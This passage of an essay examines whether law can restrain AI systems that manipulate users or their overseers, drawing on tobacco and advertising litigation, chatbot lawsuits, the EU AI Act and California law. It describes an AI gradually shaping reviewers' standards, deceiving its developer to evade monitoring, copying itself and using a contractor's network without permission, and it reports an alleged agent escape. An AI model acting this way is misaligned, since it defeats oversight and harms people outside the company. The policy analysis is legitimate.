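Developers can choose whether to take such precautions. Advertisers have had less freedom because regulators, competitors and customers can all take them to court. Hanson trusted the law to restrain AI suppliers too, and the history of advertising shows how effectively it restrains sellers who have manipulated people's judgment.

### What advertising law forbids

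The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American regulator of advertising, has had power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. Under its current policy, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to mislead anyone or that any buyer lost money.

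Sellers also need evidence before they make a factual claim. The FTC set out this duty in 1972, in a case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment that Pfizer had advertised as a fast painkiller. The commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but held that a seller who makes such a claim without a reasonable basis treats buyers unfairly, even if the claim later proves true. The duty puts the cost of testing on the company because buyers can't easily test a lotion themselves.

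Competitors can sue over false advertising under a federal statute, the Lanham Act. Consumers generally have to rely on state laws, many of which require them to show a loss.

These rules work best against false statements of fact. A picture of a cowboy smoking on horseback makes no checkable claim. The Supreme Court has also held since the 1970s that the Constitution protects truthful advertising. The FTC's power over "unfair" practices reaches further, but the agency must show a substantial injury that buyers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Most of what Galbraith meant by creating wants is therefore legal. Similarly, an AI that invents a source has deceived its reader in the ordinary sense, but it probably hasn't deceived anyone if its smooth and accurate summaries lead a manager to stop asking for sources.

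### Forty-four years of tobacco

The law can act slowly even when sellers lie, as the case of American cigarette makers shows. In January 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the main companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research.

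Smokers began suing that same year. For four decades the companies won or outlasted nearly all of the lawsuits, partly because jurors tended to think smokers had chosen the risk. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award, and her family dropped the case in 1992, nine years after it began.

The states had more success because they claimed a different injury. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and the companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. Internal documents from Brown & Williamson leaked the same year, including one from 1963 in which its chief lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

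In November 1998 the four largest tobacco manufacturers settled with 46 states, having already settled separately with the other four states. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, stop aiming their marketing at minors, and release millions of pages of documents.

The federal government brought its own case under racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and their marketing to young people. She also found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, which is literally creating demand. But an appeals court had already ruled that the law's civil provisions allow only measures to prevent future violations, so she could not make the companies hand over past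 profits and instead ordered them to publish corrections. After further appeals, the first corrections appeared in November 2017, 63 years after the Frank Statement.

A penalty that may come decades later does little to discourage a firm today. Suppose a deception brings a gain *G* now, and a penalty *L* follows after *T* years with probability *p*. If the firm discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, the penalty deters it only when

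*p* × *L* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ > *G*.

At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a delay of 44 years divides the present value of a penalty by about 8.6. If the penalty also has only an even chance of being imposed, it has to be about 17 times the gain to deter the conduct. Even a penalty that large deters only managers who care what happens to the company long after they retire. In 1998 the cigarette manufacturers raised prices by about 45 cents a pack within days of the settlement, so later smokers paid for much of the settlement.

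The settlement didn't end promotion either. Cigarette companies spent about $6.7 billion on advertising and promotion in 1998 and about $15 billion in 2003, mostly on discounts. Smoking fell from about 42 percent of American adults in 1965 to 24 percent in 1998 and about 12 percent in the early 2020s, but the first drop came before the settlement, when warnings, taxes and news about cancer were already changing people's minds. Liability came late, and its most distinctive contribution may have been making the companies' internal documents public.

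Even then, the courts condemned the companies mainly for deceiving people. The FTC came closer to judging demand creation on its own when it investigated Joe Camel, a cartoon character that R.J. Reynolds used to sell cigarettes. In 1994 the agency declined to act, because most of its commissioners saw too little evidence that the campaign had led children to smoke. It brought a case in 1997, then dropped it once the settlement had banned cartoons. Regulators had years of sales data and still disagreed about the campaign's effect, much as the advertising experiments would lead us to expect.

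### Who answers for a model

A language model has no legal personality and owns nothing, so it cannot pay damages. Claims over its behavior go to the companies that developed or deployed it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) traces the case that has gone furthest, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, through the court docket. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's companion chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which would have given it constitutional protection. She also treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims arising from ideas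 or expressions within the app.

Persuasion works mostly through ideas and expressions, so a court that followed Conway's distinction could deal with a missing age check more easily than with a gradual change in what a user believes.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia ended the case for good on October 15. No court decided whether the app had caused her son's death. As of late October, Moen had found no ruling holding a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

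Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney had offered $20 million for a permanent license to the company's intellectual property. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set a hearing for December 3 and 4 on selling its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows.

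Lawsuits can therefore hurt an AI company badly and still leave little for people who sue late, while a buyer may be able to run the same models without the old debts. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof." Tobacco companies could pay because they had cigarettes to sell for another 25 years.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is at an earlier stage. A California couple filed it in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the case with 11 others and paused them all until another judge could take charge (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team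 for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, to which that stricter standard doesn't apply. European lawmakers have settled the equivalent question. From December 9, 2026, EU member states must apply a directive that counts software, including AI, as a product.

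Several families are making a claim close to demand creation. In the memorandum that asked for coordination, their lawyers alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through a memory for intimate details, humanlike empathy, heightened sycophancy and constant availability. The families can also draw on chat transcripts, while no smoker had a record of everything a cigarette company had told him. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the father of a Lebanese boy who died in April 2026 reported that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. But a transcript can't show what a person would have believed or done without the conversations, so causation remains hard to prove.

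State governments have also sued, as they did with tobacco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on October 14, following one by Florida in June. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, which is the traditional complaint against an advertiser. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as signs that the company was manipulating users and making them dependent.

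These suits came less than four years after ChatGPT's release. States have also learned how to get money from technology companies. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to resolve claims that its platforms had addicted and harmed minors. That was 22 years after Facebook began, half the time it took to settle with the tobacco companies. When the people harmed are ordinary users, an AI developer probably can't avoid legal consequences for as long as the tobacco companies did.

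### Rules written for AI

The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation directly. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
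- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is broader than American advertising law because it covers manipulation that involves no false statement and effects that nobody intended, but it requires significant harm. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, which is when raters score a model's answers and staff decide whether to release it.

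Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European authorities without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, grave damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to these requirements and lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess.

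California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, comes closest to covering an AI that manipulates its own developer. Developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it need not have harmed anyone outside the company. Large developers must also publish how they handle the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight.

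Another California law, on companion chatbots, lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It helps people like those who sued Character Technologies but does nothing for a developer's staff.

### The missing plaintiff

Suppose the manager who stopped asking for sources works for the company that built the AI, and helps decide which version to release. It is hard to say who could sue over this. The manager has lost no money and feels well served. Her employer would be both the injured party and the defendant. If she approves a faulty version, customers may suffer later, but they would sue over the fault, and few could trace it to a change in what one reviewer expected.

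| Rule | What brings it into play | Why it may miss the manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| American deception law | A claim likely to mislead consumers | She is not a consumer, and every summary may be accurate |
| Product liability | An injury from a defective product | She has no injury to prove |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Development before release is exempt, and any harm is remote |
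| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Nothing has happened on a particular day |
| California's frontier act | Deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | The AI may have deceived nobody |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee who reports a breach or danger | Nobody has noticed one |

Shareholders could also sue a company's directors. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, allows such suits when directors made no good-faith effort to oversee the company's main risks. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. A similar suit would probably be harder to bring against the directors of an AI developer whose reviewers had grown lenient, because the developer would have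 a review system and complete records of everything it had approved.

Public-interest groups can sometimes sue when there is no other plaintiff. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's highest court eased that requirement in 2023, when it held that an organization can qualify by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice.

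But the nonprofits still needed an event to base their complaint on. They begin by alleging that in July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. The platform's owner could discover the break-in, but a slow change in reviewers' standards leaves no such trace with anyone outside the company.

Whistleblowers have stronger protection than they used to. California's frontier act protects safety employees who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous channel. Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. These rules help a worried employee who is afraid to speak, but they don't help if the whole team has become comfortable, or if the only person who felt uneasy has no breach to report.

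Financial auditing offers a better model, because its lawmakers assumed that even honest auditors become lenient over time. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years so that someone new reviews the accounts. Neither the AI Act nor California's frontier act requires a developer to rotate its reviewers or to retest their judgment on old work.

Regulators could also borrow the duty that the FTC set out in the Un-Burn case. When a developer tells the public that its staff found a model safe, it makes a factual claim that is only as reliable as the staff's judgment. A reasonable basis for that claim could include evidence that the reviewers still reject what they rejected a year earlier. No one would have to prove an injury, since the developer would be at fault for making the claim without the evidence.

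The law currently restrains firms that manipulate their customers far more than it restrains an AI that manipulates its overseers. Cigarette makers were sued from the first year of their campaign and still continued it for decades. The corporate record therefore understates the risk of an AI shaping its overseers inside the company that develops it.

### What a penalty can reach

A fine influences a firm because the people who run it expect to be worse off. They may lose bonuses, jobs or, in criminal cases, their freedom, and they can change the firm's behavior before a court rules. But a verdict against OpenAI could change a model's behavior only if the company worked out which behavior had led to the verdict and then trained the model to behave differently.

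Retraining a model is quick, but the company must first want to know what went wrong. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whatever the merits of that defense, a company can make such an argument more easily if it has not looked for harm. A developer that measures how its products change people's judgment creates documents that plaintiffs may read out in court, as they did with Brown & Williamson's. If the law required developers to measure these effects, they would lose the legal advantage of not looking.

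A model that plans ahead might respond to the law directly, but only if it foresaw a penalty that would interfere with its goals. Some legal scholars have asked how the law could impose such a penalty.

### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that match human abilities, plan strategically and have goals their owners did not intend. They argue that threats alone would achieve little, because the owner of such a system already has every reason to shut it down or reprogram it, since a replacement with better-matched goals would be worth more.

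Suppose an AI places value *V* on being able to go on pursuing its goals, and there is a probability *q* that its owner will shut it down even if it behaves. A threat to shut it down for misbehaving then puts only (1 − *q*)*V* at stake. If *q* is 90 percent, the threat is a tenth as strong as it would be against an AI that expected to survive.

Salib and Goldstein think that under current law, people and such AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. The illustrative payoffs below list the human side's result first.

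| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

They think a promise not to shut AIs down would not solve this, because people could not credibly commit to keeping it as AIs grew more powerful, and any gain to one side would be a loss to the other. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, which corporations already have. An AI might then sell a cure for a disease in return for computing power, and both sides would gain. They argue that such bargains could continue for a long time, because even people who are worse than AIs at every task would be *relatively* better at some, and AIs would benefit from buying that work.

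If trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 6 to each, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. War is also still stable, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack. With these numbers, a side does better on average by keeping the peace only if the other side is more than one-third likely to keep it. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that their proposal removes the danger. They call these rights a precondition for imposing legal duties on AIs, and an AI with property would at least have something to lose in court.

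Their model covers open conflict, but an AI that shapes its overseers can get what it wants without any conflict. People whose standards have fallen are content, so they neither attack nor sue. The proposal could even strengthen the incentive to shape overseers, because an AI that sells services under contract and keeps the proceeds would gain from every repeat customer, unlike an AI trained on separately scored answers.

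Rights would also do little about a correction-seeking agent, since it doesn't resist shutdown. If it shapes its overseers only as a by-product of its work, it has no plan that a sanction could deter.

### Corporations run by AI

Before a court can punish an AI, it has to decide which AI to punish. In *How to Count AIs* (March 2026), Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a person who asks an assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, which call on still others. Three months later, federal agents arrive and say the network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that authorized the change.

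Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity connects each AI action to a responsible person, as banks must connect accounts to customers. "Thick" identity picks out an AI actor with stable goals of its own, so that a penalty falls on the AI that chose to do the harm. They expect that holding only people liable will become inadequate as AIs make more decisions that no person reviews.

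They propose the "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. An action without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's. A-corps would need new law, since Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human.

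The certificate makes thin identity fairly simple, because it can be traced to an owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. AIs need computing power and money for almost any goal, so a manager would share control only with AIs whose goals it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would act like single agents and avoid breaking the law, because paying damages would use up resources they need.

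Much depends on how strict that selection would be. The advertisers who lost money for years and stayed in business show that it is often lax among human firms. An A-corp would also earn money from customers as readily by persuading them as by serving them. An A-corp with few assets could run up liabilities it couldn't pay, as Character Technologies' bankruptcy suggests.

Overseer shaping complicates the owner's liability. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. But an owner would know the business largely through reports written by its AI manager. She would be in the same position as the manager who stopped asking for sources, except that the law expects her to notice problems. If the reports had gradually taught her to expect less, she would have a good defense, because no reasonable person in her place would have seen anything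 wrong. She would also be the most natural person to sue the A-corp, but she would probably not do so because she would be satisfied with it.

There also wouldn't always be a single culprit. A person's standards may shift over two years of reading work by six versions of a model from three suppliers, each contributing a little. The certificates would still help an investigator, who could use them to find out which A-corp had supplied each report and then have someone new judge the early reports.
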